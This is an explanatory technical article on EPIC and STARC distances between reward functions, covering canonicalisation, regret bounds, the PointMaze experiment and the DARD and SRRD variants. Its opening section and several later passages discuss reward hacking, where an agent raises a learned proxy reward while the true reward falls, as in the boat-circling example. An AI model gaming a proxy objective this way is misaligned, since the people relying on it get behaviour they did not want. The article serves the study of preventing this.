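# EPIC and STARC distances as radii for sets of plausible true reward functions

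## What a ball of reward functions claims, and the terms needed to state it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect a high total of numerical reward, which is calculated by a reward function. For many practical tasks, nobody knows how to write down a reward function that captures what the designers want, so developers fit one to data, such as people's choices between two recorded behaviours. The fitted function is the learned reward, and training optimises it. The true reward is the unknown function by which people should judge the resulting behaviour. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as proxies for the designer's objective. Training can raise the proxy while the true reward falls, which researchers call reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing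 Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) and STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) are distances between reward functions. They ignore certain changes to a reward function that do not affect which behaviour scores higher, and theorems connect a small distance with a small loss of true reward.

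Such theorems suggest a way round the main difficulty, that nobody can check a guarantee about the true reward against the true reward itself. The guarantee has to hold for every function that might plausibly be the true one. One proposal is to limit the damage over a ball of reward functions, meaning all those within some distance of the learned reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use an angle as the distance in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat every reward within a given angle of the proxy as a possible true reward and work out when training must stop to be safe for all of them.

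Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that measuring a learned reward's accuracy on a test set only covers the kind of data in that set, and optimisation moves the agent away from that data. Another check is to train a policy on the learned reward and score it by the true one, but this takes a lot of computation, needs access to the true reward, and doesn't separate faults in the reward from faults in the training. A distance backed by a theorem would cover policies that no training run has yet produced.

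### Policies, values and regret

The standard model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function τ that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition (a state, an action and the next state). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The theory assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and the agent can reach every state.

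The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …]

The same number has a second form, on which most of the geometry rests. The occupancy measure of a policy is the vector of discounted frequencies with which the policy visits each transition:

η(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the transition at time t is (s, a, s′))

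The value of a policy is then the dot product J(π) = η · R, which multiplies each transition's frequency by its reward and adds the results. η depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners all come from deterministic policies. Karwowski and colleagues give its dimension as |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

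The smallest useful example has one state and three actions, all of which lead back to that state. The learned reward is (1, 0, −1) for actions 1, 2 and 3. A policy is three probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle with one action at each corner. Every value has the same factor 1/(1 − γ), which cancels in every comparison below. Without it, a policy's value under the learned reward is the probability of action 1 minus the probability of action 3.

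Now write L for the learned reward and T for the true reward. Regret is the true reward lost by moving from one policy to another, J_T(π₁) − J_T(π₂). The raw figure means little, because doubling T doubles it without changing anything about which behaviour is better. Normalised regret divides by the gap between the best and the worst policy:

[J_T(π₁) − J_T(π₂)] / [max J_T − min J_T], where J_L(π₂) ≥ J_L(π₁)

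It never exceeds 1. The condition at the end excludes moves that lower the learned reward, since optimising that reward cannot bring them about. The policy π₁ may be the best possible policy under T, or just the one the developers had before training began.

### Changes that leave the order of policies alone

Three kinds of change to a reward function do not affect any comparison between policies. The simplest is positive scaling, which multiplies R, and therefore every value, by a constant c > 0.

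Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Along a trajectory, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the discounted return, the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. Adding a constant c to all rewards is a special case, with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) in every state.

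S′-redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state while keeping its expected value for each state and action. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 2 for reaching one and 0 for reaching the other can be replaced by a reward of 1 for reaching either, because the expected reward is still 1. Rewards on transitions that never happen can change freely.

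Skalse (2025) proves in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions put all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The sums above show that these changes preserve the order. Conversely, because value is linear in the occupancy measure, two rewards that order the whole polytope the same way must have values satisfying J₁ = aJ₂ + b for some positive a. Scaling removes a and shaping removes b, which leaves two rewards with identical values. A count of dimensions then shows that shaping and redistribution account for any remaining difference.

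The count also shows roughly how much of a reward function has no effect on how it ranks policies. The random test environments in the STARC paper have 32 states and 4 actions, so a reward function has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 entries. Removing shaping and redistribution leaves 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions, the same as the polytope.

There is a catch in the third change. Potential shaping is harmless whatever the transition function, but redistribution preserves expected values only for the transition function that defined them. Two rewards that are equivalent in a simulator may disagree in the real system, if the real system moves between states with different probabilities. (EPIC ignores only scaling and shaping; STARC metrics ignore all three changes and so depend on the environment.)

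### Why ordinary distance fails

In the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues reject L2 distance as a way to compare reward functions because it doesn't track whether they rank policies the same way. L2 distance treats each reward function as a list of numbers and takes the square root of the summed squared differences. In the three-action example, the rewards (1, 0, −1) and (100, 0, −100) agree about every pair of policies, yet their L2 distance is about 140. The distance between (0.01, 0, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0, 0.01) is less than 0.03, although they disagree about every pair of policies that they do not both score as equal.

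An L2 ball of radius 1.5 around the learned reward (1, 0, −1) has the zero reward in its interior, so it contains a sufficiently scaled-down copy of every reward function, including the exact opposite of the learned one. Yet it excludes (100, 0, −100), which is the learned reward in different units. L2 distance can still be useful, but only after both rewards have been put into a standard form. This step, called canonicalisation, maps all rewards that differ by harmless changes to one representative, and both EPIC and STARC begin with a version of it.

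Defining a reward ball requires a pseudometric on reward functions. A pseudometric d is never negative, is zero from any object to itself, is symmetric, and obeys the triangle inequality d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). It differs from an ordinary distance in that it may also be zero between two different objects, and here it should be zero between equivalent rewards. The reward ball of radius ε around the learned reward L is the set of all R with d(L, R) ≤ ε.

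"Ball" is a slightly misleading word for this set, because the set is unbounded in the raw space of reward functions. If it contains a reward, it also contains every reward at distance zero from that one, however large the values. By the triangle inequality, any two candidates for the true reward are still at most 2ε apart under the chosen distance.

### What the claim consists of

"The true reward is within ε, so hacking is bounded" means that if d(L, T) ≤ ε, then every move from π₁ to π₂ with J_L(π₂) ≥ J_L(π₁) has a normalised regret of at most U · ε, for some constant U. A usable guarantee requires a distance, a value for U, a radius, evidence for the radius, and a class of policies over which the statement holds.

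The distance determines which rewards count as near, and a poor choice makes the results that depend on it useless, as happened with L2 above. The constant U converts distance into a bound on lost reward, and it must be small enough for that bound to rule something out. With U = 20 and ε = 0.1, the bound on normalised regret is 2, which excludes nothing because normalised regret cannot exceed 1.

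The radius has to be large enough to include the true reward and small enough for the bound to be informative. Karwowski and colleagues note that if their angle is too small, the resulting policy may in the worst case do as badly as one trained with no precautions. If the angle is larger than necessary, the guarantee still holds, but training stops earlier than it needs to and the policy earns less reward than it could have.

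Evidence for the radius has to come from outside the geometry, because no theorem about d determines where T lies. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the radius from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, or directly if developers have a costly but trustworthy way to evaluate the true reward, such as expert judgement.

The set of policies is easy to overlook. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if some change of policy within the set raises one reward and lowers the other. One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, and the learned reward is the same except that it omits the kitchen. If the robot can choose any set of rooms, the pair is unhackable, because no change from one set to another raises the learned reward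 and lowers the true one.

The result changes, however, if the robot can act at random. Suppose it starts by always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half of the time, which earns 0.5 in learned reward and 1.5 in true reward. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, 60 percent of the time, it earns 0.6 in both, which raises the learned reward by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.9. When the class includes all randomised policies, only equivalent or trivial pairs are unhackable, so a guarantee over a ball has to limit the size of the loss.

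### The three-action example as a circle

With one state, there is only one possible next state, so redistribution does nothing and shaping adds the same constant to all three rewards. Subtracting the average removes that constant and leaves three numbers that sum to zero, which define a point in a plane. Dividing this vector by its length removes the scale and puts the point on a circle of radius 1. Every reward function maps to a point on this circle, except those that give the same reward for all three actions. Those functions rank all three actions equally, and subtracting the average turns them into the zero vector, which has no direction.

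The learned reward (1, 0, −1) is already centred, and the natural distance from it is the angle around the circle. The table lists rewards around the circle in the direction that raises action 2's reward relative to action 1's, and also includes the learned reward's opposite, (−1, 0, 1).

| Reward | After centring | Angle from learned reward | Actions, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, −1) | 0° | 1, 2, 3 |
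| (3, 2, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | 0° | 1, 2, 3 |
| (1, 0.2, −1.2) | (1, 0.2, −1.2) | 9° | 1, 2, 3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.33, 0.33, −0.67) | 30° | 1 and 2 level, then 3 |
| (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | 60° | 2, 1, 3 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) | 180° | 3, 2, 1 |

A ball of radius θ is the arc that reaches θ to either side of the learned reward. If θ is less than 30°, every reward in the arc ranks the three actions in the same order. If θ is 60°, the arc includes (0, 1, −1). If that is the true reward, moving from action 2 to action 1 raises the learned reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0. The best and worst policies differ by 2 in true reward, so the normalised regret is one half.

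Even a narrow arc allows some loss, because policies can mix actions. Suppose the true reward is the one at 9°, which ranks all three actions in the same order as the learned reward. Always taking action 2 earns 0 in learned reward and 0.2 in true reward. Taking action 1 with probability 0.55 and action 3 with probability 0.45 earns 0.1 in learned reward and 0.01 in true reward. Switching to the mixture therefore loses 0.19 in true reward out of a range of 2.2, a normalised regret of about 0.09.

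In larger environments the circle becomes a sphere and the arc becomes a cap, and a radius that covers much of the circle can cover very little of the sphere. A radius of 60° covers a third of the circle. For an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, the sphere is in 96 dimensions, and the same radius covers less than a millionth of its surface. In their experiments, Karwowski and colleagues rely on the related fact that two reward vectors drawn at random in many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

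## Measuring the distance with EPIC

In the three-action example, subtracting the average and dividing by the length was enough to make rewards comparable. With more than one state, potential shaping can add a different amount to each transition, so subtracting a single average no longer removes it. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) developed a replacement for the subtraction step and named the resulting distance EPIC. They believed it was the first method for evaluating reward functions quantitatively without training a policy.

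Besides the computation required, "Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" gives another reason not to evaluate a learned reward function by training a policy on it: the policy can perform well even when the reward function is wrong. Suppose a user prefers state A to state B and state B to state C, but the agent has learned the order A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and its behavior looks correct. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state, instead of B. Comparing the learned reward function directly with the user's would reveal the mistake before deployment.

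### The canonical form

EPIC first replaces each reward function R with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The lower-case letters stand for the transition in question. S and S′ are drawn independently from one distribution over states, A is drawn from a distribution over actions, and E is the average over all draws. The average of R(s, A, S′) is therefore the mean reward for leaving s, that of R(s′, A, S′) is the mean reward for leaving s′, and that of R(S, A, S′) is the overall mean reward.

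Suppose we shape R with a potential Φ. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both the transition's reward and the mean reward for leaving s. The formula subtracts that mean, so Φ(s) cancels. Shaping also adds γΦ(s′) to the transition's reward and subtracts Φ(s′) from the mean reward for leaving s′. The formula adds γ times that mean, so Φ(s′) cancels too. The last term removes the remaining multiples of the average potential, along with any constant added to all rewards.

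A case with two states, X and Y, one action and γ = 0.9 shows the arithmetic. Let the reward consist of nothing but shaping, with Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 10. Going from X to X then earns 0, X to Y earns 9, Y to X earns −10 and Y to Y earns −1. If the two states are equally likely, the mean reward for leaving X is 4.5, the mean for leaving Y is −5.5, and the overall mean is −0.5. The canonical reward for going from X to Y is

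9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0

and the other three transitions also come to 0. This is the right answer, since the original reward never favoured one policy over another.

The formula does not include the transition function τ, so EPIC draws S′ whether or not the environment can move from s to S′. Gleave and colleagues chose this because a transition impossible in training may become possible in deployment. Most of the later criticism of EPIC stems from this choice.

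### From correlation to an angle

The second step needs a coverage distribution, which is a distribution over transitions on which to compare the two rewards. EPIC takes the canonical rewards of transitions drawn from it and computes their Pearson correlation ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. The distance is

D(R₁, R₂) = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so this step removes the effect of scale. Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, uncorrelated ones at about 0.71, and exact opposites at 1.

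Skalse and colleagues prove that ρ is the cosine of the angle θ between the two canonical rewards when each transition is weighted by its probability. The distance is then sin(θ/2), by the half-angle formula. This requires the coverage distribution to match the distributions in the canonical formula, where the state, action and next state are independent. Gleave and colleagues allow the two to differ, and Skalse and colleagues point out that some of the theoretical results then fail.

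With only one state, the first and third of the added terms cancel, and the formula reduces to the reward minus its average, as on the circle. Rotating the learned reward (1, 0, −1) by 10 degrees towards action 2 gives roughly (0.885, 0.2, −1.085). The correlation between the two is cos 10°, or 0.985, and the EPIC distance is sin 5°, about 0.087. Because of the square root in the EPIC distance, small disagreements look larger in the distance than in the correlation. For small angles, each degree adds a little under 0.009 to the distance, so a ball of EPIC radius 0.1 reaches about 11.5 degrees to either side of the learned reward.

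In a large environment, a program estimates the averages from samples. The computation required is proportional to the number of sampled transitions times the number of state-action pairs used in each average. For PointMass, a simulated task in which an agent moves along a line towards the origin, Gleave and colleagues made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, with 95 percent confidence intervals at most 0.023 wide. They estimated that training policies on the rewards would have taken more than four hours.

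Gleave and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which skips the canonical form and correlates the total rewards of whole episodes. It fails when episodes begin in different states, because shaping then adds a different amount to each total. In PointMass, a reward for being at the origin and a shaped version of it were 0.56 apart by this method, while their estimated EPIC distance was below 0.001.

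### The regret theorem and its constant

The main theorem of Gleave and colleagues concerns optimal policies in environments with finitely many states and actions. If π_T is optimal for the true reward T and π_L is optimal for the learned reward L, then

J_T(π_T) − J_T(π_L) ≤ 16 · K · ‖T‖ · D(L, T) / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. For every transition and time step, K times the transition's coverage probability must be at least each policy's probability of making that transition at that step. If an optimal policy makes a transition with zero coverage probability, no K is large enough and the theorem doesn't apply.

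The appendix defines the L2 norm ‖T‖ using an expectation over a probability distribution, so it is the root mean square of the rewards, not the Euclidean length of the reward vector. With 400 equally weighted transitions, the Euclidean length is 20 times the root mean square, and substituting it would make the theorem's bound 20 times looser.

The 16 is the product of three factors in the proof:

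- EPIC is half the L2 distance between the standardised rewards, which gives a factor of 2.
- If two rewards differ by δ on average over the coverage distribution, the value of either optimal policy can change by at most Kδ/(1 − γ). The regret involves two such changes, which gives another 2.
- Going back from the standardised reward to the original gives a factor of 4, because the canonical form is a sum of four terms and none of them has a larger norm than the reward itself.

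Each of these steps assumes the worst case, so the combined bound is very loose. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 conceivable transitions. Under uniform coverage, each has probability 1/400, so K can be as high as 400. With γ = 0.9 and a norm of 1, the bound multiplies the distance by 16 × 400 / 0.1 = 64,000. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, every policy's value lies between −10 and 10, so regret cannot exceed 20 whatever the distance. The bound therefore improves on this limit only when the distance is below 20/64,000, or about 0.0003. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.9999998, which seems out of reach for any reward-learning method.

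The three-action example has much better coverage, with K = 3, but the theorem's bound is still too loose to be useful. If the true reward is the one at 10 degrees, whose norm is about 0.82, the bound on regret is 16 × 3 × 0.82 × 0.087, or about 3.4, while the best and worst actions differ by only 1.97. (Both figures omit the same factor of 1/(1 − γ).) The actual regret is zero, because action 1 is best under both rewards. The angle would have to be below about 6 degrees for the bound to rule out even the worst action.

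A smaller K would raise the useful distance. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions and leaving out unlikely or impossible ones. If each state and action in the larger example led to a single next state, only 40 transitions would be possible, and covering them uniformly would reduce K to 40 and raise the useful distance to about 0.003. But the next state would then depend on the state and action, so the coverage distribution would no longer match the independent draws in the canonical formula, and the identity used in the proof might no longer hold.

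The theorem establishes that regret goes to zero as the distance does, as long as the coverage condition holds. It also covers only optimal policies, a gap that is easier to close. Training rarely produces an exactly optimal policy, and reward hacking can happen at any stage of training. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to every pair of policies in which the second scores at least as high as the first under the learned reward. Their version holds for all transition functions with a single constant, and it still depends on ‖T‖.

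### The PointMaze experiment

Gleave and colleagues also tested whether the distance predicts how well trained policies perform. Their 2020 experiment was small by current standards, using neural network reward models with two hidden layers of 32 units. In the PointMaze task, a simulated point must get around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers knew the true reward and used it to generate training data for four reward models. One learned by regression on reward labels and another from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations while training a policy to imitate them. One AIRL model used only states, and the other used both states and actions.

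"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" measures each model's EPIC distance from the true reward under three kinds of coverage: a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switches between the two. It then trains new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall moved. The table shows the average true return over nine training runs, and higher is better.

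| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
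| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, EPIC distance separated the good from the bad under all three kinds of coverage. Regression and preference learning gave policies about as good as those trained on the true reward, while the AIRL rewards gave poor ones. The distance also followed regret closely during reward model training. In the test maze, policies trained on the preference model did better than those trained on the true reward. A reward can be easier to optimise than the true one without being more accurate, and a distance between rewards does not measure ease of optimisation.

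The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the training maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05. New policies trained from scratch on the same rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original policies made and wrong on others.

Mirage shows the same problem most clearly. It is a reward written by hand to defeat the distances being tested. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it gives a higher reward than the goal. That state is far from the start and on the other side of the wall, so a random policy seldom reaches it, and the expert has no reason to go there. Under random coverage, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 (95 percent interval 0.003 to 0.035), smaller than that of any learned model. Yet policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained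 on the worst AIRL model. The distance rose to 0.397 only under the mixture, which often gets round the wall and then wanders off.

This is consistent with the theorem. A policy trained on Mirage goes to a place with very little probability under the coverage distribution, so K is enormous and a distance of 0.017 guarantees nothing. A reward ball whose radius was measured under one coverage distribution may therefore exclude the true reward under another. The mixture worked here because the researchers had an expert policy and its detours happened to reach the mirage.

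Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. Confining a random policy to a small square that excluded the goal raised the regression model's distance from 0.036 to 0.705, while Mirage's distance was 0.00003.

The theorem for finite environments doesn't apply directly to PointMaze, which has continuous states and actions. In a continuous space, the transitions an optimal policy makes may form a set so thin that the coverage distribution gives it zero probability. A reward could then take any values on that set without changing the EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out in a second theorem by limiting how fast rewards can change from one transition to a nearby one. Instead of K, the second bound has an extra term that measures how far the optimal policies' transitions lie from the coverage distribution, and a small EPIC distance doesn't make that term small. Gleave and colleagues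 report no value of either bound for PointMaze. The table is evidence that smaller EPIC distances went with better policies in one task, when coverage was good.

### What the reward's norm conceals

The theorem's bound is proportional to ‖T‖, the typical size of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should instead be judged against the gap between the best and the worst policy. They call a distance sound if some constant times the distance always bounds regret normalised by this gap, and they prove that EPIC is not sound, whatever the transition function.

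For example, suppose an agent repeatedly presses a red or a blue button, and after each press a coin toss determines which of two rooms it enters next. The true reward is 100 for entering the first room, −100 for entering the second, and an extra 1 for pressing red. The learned reward is the same except that it gives the extra 1 for pressing blue. No policy affects the coin, so a policy's expected reward depends only on which buttons it presses, and the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Optimising the learned reward therefore leads to the worst policy under the true reward, with a normalised regret of 1. Yet with all transitions weighted equally, the EPIC distance is only 0.005, because the rooms account for nearly all the variation in both rewards. If the room rewards were 10,000 and −10,000, the distance would be 0.00005.

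The room payments average to zero for every state and action, so they are a case of S′-redistribution, which EPIC leaves in place.

The same environment shows the opposite error. The true reward ranks all policies identically to a reward that gives 1 for pressing red and 0 otherwise, so optimising one also optimises the other. Yet their EPIC distance is about 0.71, the same as for unrelated rewards. Skalse and colleagues call a distance complete if it also bounds worst-case normalised regret from below, so that a large distance always means a large loss is possible. They prove that EPIC isn't complete either.

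How much this affects a reward ball depends on the learned reward at its centre. If that reward includes the room payments, a ball of radius 0.005 contains a reward that completely reverses the policy order. If it consists only of the button payment, every reward within that radius ranks the buttons the same way. A developer using EPIC would therefore need to know how much of the learned reward's variation the agent's choices can affect, which depends on the transition function.

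The best defence of EPIC is that Gleave and colleagues designed it for a different purpose, which was to provide a distance that remains reliable when the dynamics are unknown or change after training. Suppose someone replaces the coin with a door, so that the agent chooses its room. An agent trained on the learned reward now always enters the first room and presses blue. It loses 1 point per step out of a possible range of 201, a normalised regret of about 0.005, so the EPIC distance was about right for that environment. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that independence from the dynamics was part of EPIC's design.

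Gleave and colleagues give their own example, with two rewards on a grid of nine squares. If every move succeeds, both rewards have the same optimal policy. If the agent sometimes slips, the optimal policies differ, because under one reward it is worth taking a penalty of 1 to stay away from a square with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27. Someone who watched trained agents only in the version without slipping could easily conclude that the rewards were equivalent.

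They also argue that no distance could be complete across arbitrary environments. If the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same expected reward, and regret is zero however much the reward functions differ. (This assumes that rewards don't depend on the action itself, though for the buttons they do.) So any distance that is independent of the dynamics will be incomplete.

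The defence is weaker against the objection that EPIC is unsound. The claim about reward balls requires a bound on normalised regret, which EPIC cannot provide even when the dynamics are known. A developer who can sample from the deployment environment but uses EPIC anyway gives up that bound in exchange for robustness to environments in which the agent may never operate.

### Two attempts at repair

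The canonical formula also has a practical drawback. On a 10 × 10 grid with four moves, it averages over 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 conceivable transitions, of which at most 400, or 1 percent, can happen. A hand-written reward function defines a value for the other 99 percent, but a learned one has had no data there, so its outputs may be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. EPIC's averages include this transition, even though no training data could show what reward it deserves.

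Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), keeps the shape of the formula and changes how it draws states:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that the environment might reach from s, and S″ one that it might reach from s′, according to a model of the environment. Potential shaping still cancels, and nearly all the transitions in the averages are possible. But the last term pairs S′ with a state reached from s′, and the agent may be unable to move from one to the other. Wulfe and colleagues accept this as a small error. They tested DARD on learned rewards in two simulated settings, multi-agent navigation and a robotic arm, and report that it predicted policy performance significantly better than the baselines. DARD suits physical environments whose dynamics are unlikely to change between training and deployment.

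DARD has no regret bound, so a small DARD distance does not guarantee that little reward is lost. Skalse and colleagues also doubt that its formula is the right way to use the dynamics. The last term depends on s and s′ jointly, which no potential shaping can do, so it is unclear whether a reward and its DARD version rank policies the same way. That term also includes impossible transitions, which can distort the distance. In one of their examples, three states follow each other in a fixed cycle. Two rewards are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones, but the DARD distance between them is still positive.

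EPIC also has trouble when the available data cover only a few of the possible transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, trace this to the step in which the average potentials cancel. That step requires S and S′ to have the same distribution. Otherwise, the canonical reward still contains γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)]. The averages also require rewards for transitions that nobody has sampled. DARD uses more realistic transitions, but Nyanhongo and colleagues find that it is also highly sensitive to unsampled ones.

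Their distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds expectation terms to the canonical formula so that it tolerates a wider range of sample distributions. They tested it in seven domains, from grid worlds to the video game StarCraft II and the medical dataset MIMIC-IV, and report that it was more robust than EPIC and DARD when samples were sparse. In the last experiment, they inferred reward functions from the behaviour of different agents and used each distance to classify which agent a reward came from. SRRD did better at placing rewards from the same agent close together and rewards from different agents further apart. This is useful for recognising agents by their behaviour, but a distance that does it well need not bound how much true reward an agent loses by optimising the wrong function.

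## Measuring the distance with STARC metrics

EPIC did not detect the complete disagreement in the button example because it doesn't remove S′-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues designed STARC metrics to remove both redistribution and shaping before comparing two rewards. A STARC metric has three components, and each way of choosing them gives a different metric.

### The recipe

- A canonicalisation function c turns each reward R into a standard version c(R). It must be linear, and c(R) may differ from R only by shaping and redistribution. Two rewards must have the same standard version exactly when they differ only by these changes.
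- A norm n measures the size of a standard version. Dividing by it removes the effect of scale.
- A metric m measures the distance between the results. It must agree with some norm up to constant factors.

The standardised reward and the distance are then

s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R))

d(L, T) = m(s(L), s(T))

If c(R) is zero everywhere, all policies have the same value under R, and s(R) is zero. EPIC has the same three steps, but its canonical form does not qualify as c because it removes only shaping. If c qualifies, Skalse's theorem on equivalent rewards implies that the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

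### Two ways to canonicalise

Value-adjusted levelling, or VAL, is the easier canonicalisation to compute:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

Here S′ is a next state drawn from the environment's transition function, and E is the average over such draws. V(s) is the expected discounted reward that a fixed policy π collects from state s onwards. The policy can be any policy, such as one that acts at random, as long as it is the same for every reward.

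Averaging R(s, a, S′) over next states removes redistribution, because it keeps only the expected reward for each state and action. The other two terms are potential shaping with V as the potential, and they cancel any shaping already present. By the telescoping sum, shaping R with a potential Φ lowers the value of every state s by Φ(s). The formula then subtracts V(s) − Φ(s) instead of V(s), which cancels the −Φ(s) in the shaped reward, and the terms in Φ(S′) cancel in the same way.

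The remainder is the advantage of action a in state s, which is how much better it is to take a and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

In the button example, let π press each button half of the time. The room rewards average to zero, so the expected true reward under π is 0.5 per step, and V is 0.5/(1 − γ) in both rooms. The terms −V(s) + γV(S′) sum to −0.5. The canonical reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for pressing red and −0.5 for pressing blue. For the learned reward, which gives the extra 1 for blue, the signs are reversed. The two standardised rewards are exact opposites, as they should be, whereas EPIC put them only 0.005 apart. The reward that gives 1 for red and nothing for the rooms has the same canonical form as the true reward, so its distance from the true reward is zero.

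The other canonicalisation picks the reward with the smallest L2 norm among all those that differ from R only by shaping and redistribution. The rewards that differ from the zero reward only by these changes form a linear subspace, Y. Every reward splits uniquely into a part in Y and a part perpendicular to Y. Shaping and redistribution change only the part in Y, so removing that part gives the canonical form. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding back any nonzero element of Y would increase the norm. Skalse and colleagues call this canonicalisation minimal and show that minimal canonicalisations lead to tighter regret bounds. They left it out of their experiments because it takes too much computation.

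A reward belongs to Y when it gives every policy the same value, meaning it is perpendicular to every difference between two occupancy measures. The directions perpendicular to Y are therefore those in which occupancy measures can differ, and the minimal canonicalisation projects a reward onto them. The projected angle is the angle between two rewards after this projection. Skalse and colleagues allow the angle as a choice of m, so the projected angle is a STARC metric. With one state, the projection subtracts the average reward, and the projected angle is the angle on the circle of three-action rewards.

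The numerical distance between two rewards depends on the scale. If two rewards are at a projected angle θ and each is divided by its length, the L2 distance between them is 2 sin(θ/2), so opposite rewards are 2 apart and perpendicular rewards are about 1.41 apart. EPIC halves this distance, which puts perpendicular rewards 0.71 apart, while dividing the angle by 180° puts them 0.5 apart. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which also uses a STARC metric, reports that almost all reward functions have a distance close to 0.5. Depending on the scale, a radius of 0.5 may therefore be strict or rule out very little.

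### Why a small distance limits the loss

All STARC metrics are sound. For each environment and each metric there is a constant U such that, for all rewards L and T and all policies with J_L(π₂) ≥ J_L(π₁),

J_T(π₁) − J_T(π₂) ≤ U · (max J_T − min J_T) · d(L, T)

The proof first compares the standardised rewards s(L) and s(T). If their corresponding entries differ by at most some amount, then any policy's values under the two differ by at most that amount divided by 1 − γ, because the discounted frequencies of a policy's transitions add up to 1/(1 − γ). This largest possible gap in value, δ, is at most a constant times d(L, T).

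Now write Ĵ for values under the standardised rewards. Standardising doesn't change the order of policies, so π₂ still scores at least as high as π₁ under the learned reward. Hence

Ĵ_T(π₁) ≤ Ĵ_L(π₁) + δ ≤ Ĵ_L(π₂) + δ ≤ Ĵ_T(π₂) + 2δ

Moving from π₁ to π₂ loses at most 2δ in standardised true reward, because the learned reward can undervalue π₁ by at most δ and overvalue π₂ by at most δ.

The remaining step is to convert the loss back into the units of T. Canonicalising shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so the shift cancels in the difference between two policies' values, and multiplying by n(c(T)) undoes the earlier division. The loss in true reward is therefore at most 2δ · n(c(T)). The proof then replaces n(c(T)) with a constant times the gap in value between the best and worst policies.

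That last replacement works for STARC but not for EPIC. Zero is the only STARC-canonical reward that gives all policies the same value, so the gap in value between the best and worst policies is a norm on these rewards. Any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant factors of each other, so the size of a STARC-canonical reward is at most a constant times this gap. An EPIC-canonical reward can be any size and still give all policies the same value, as the room payments do, so no such constant exists for EPIC.

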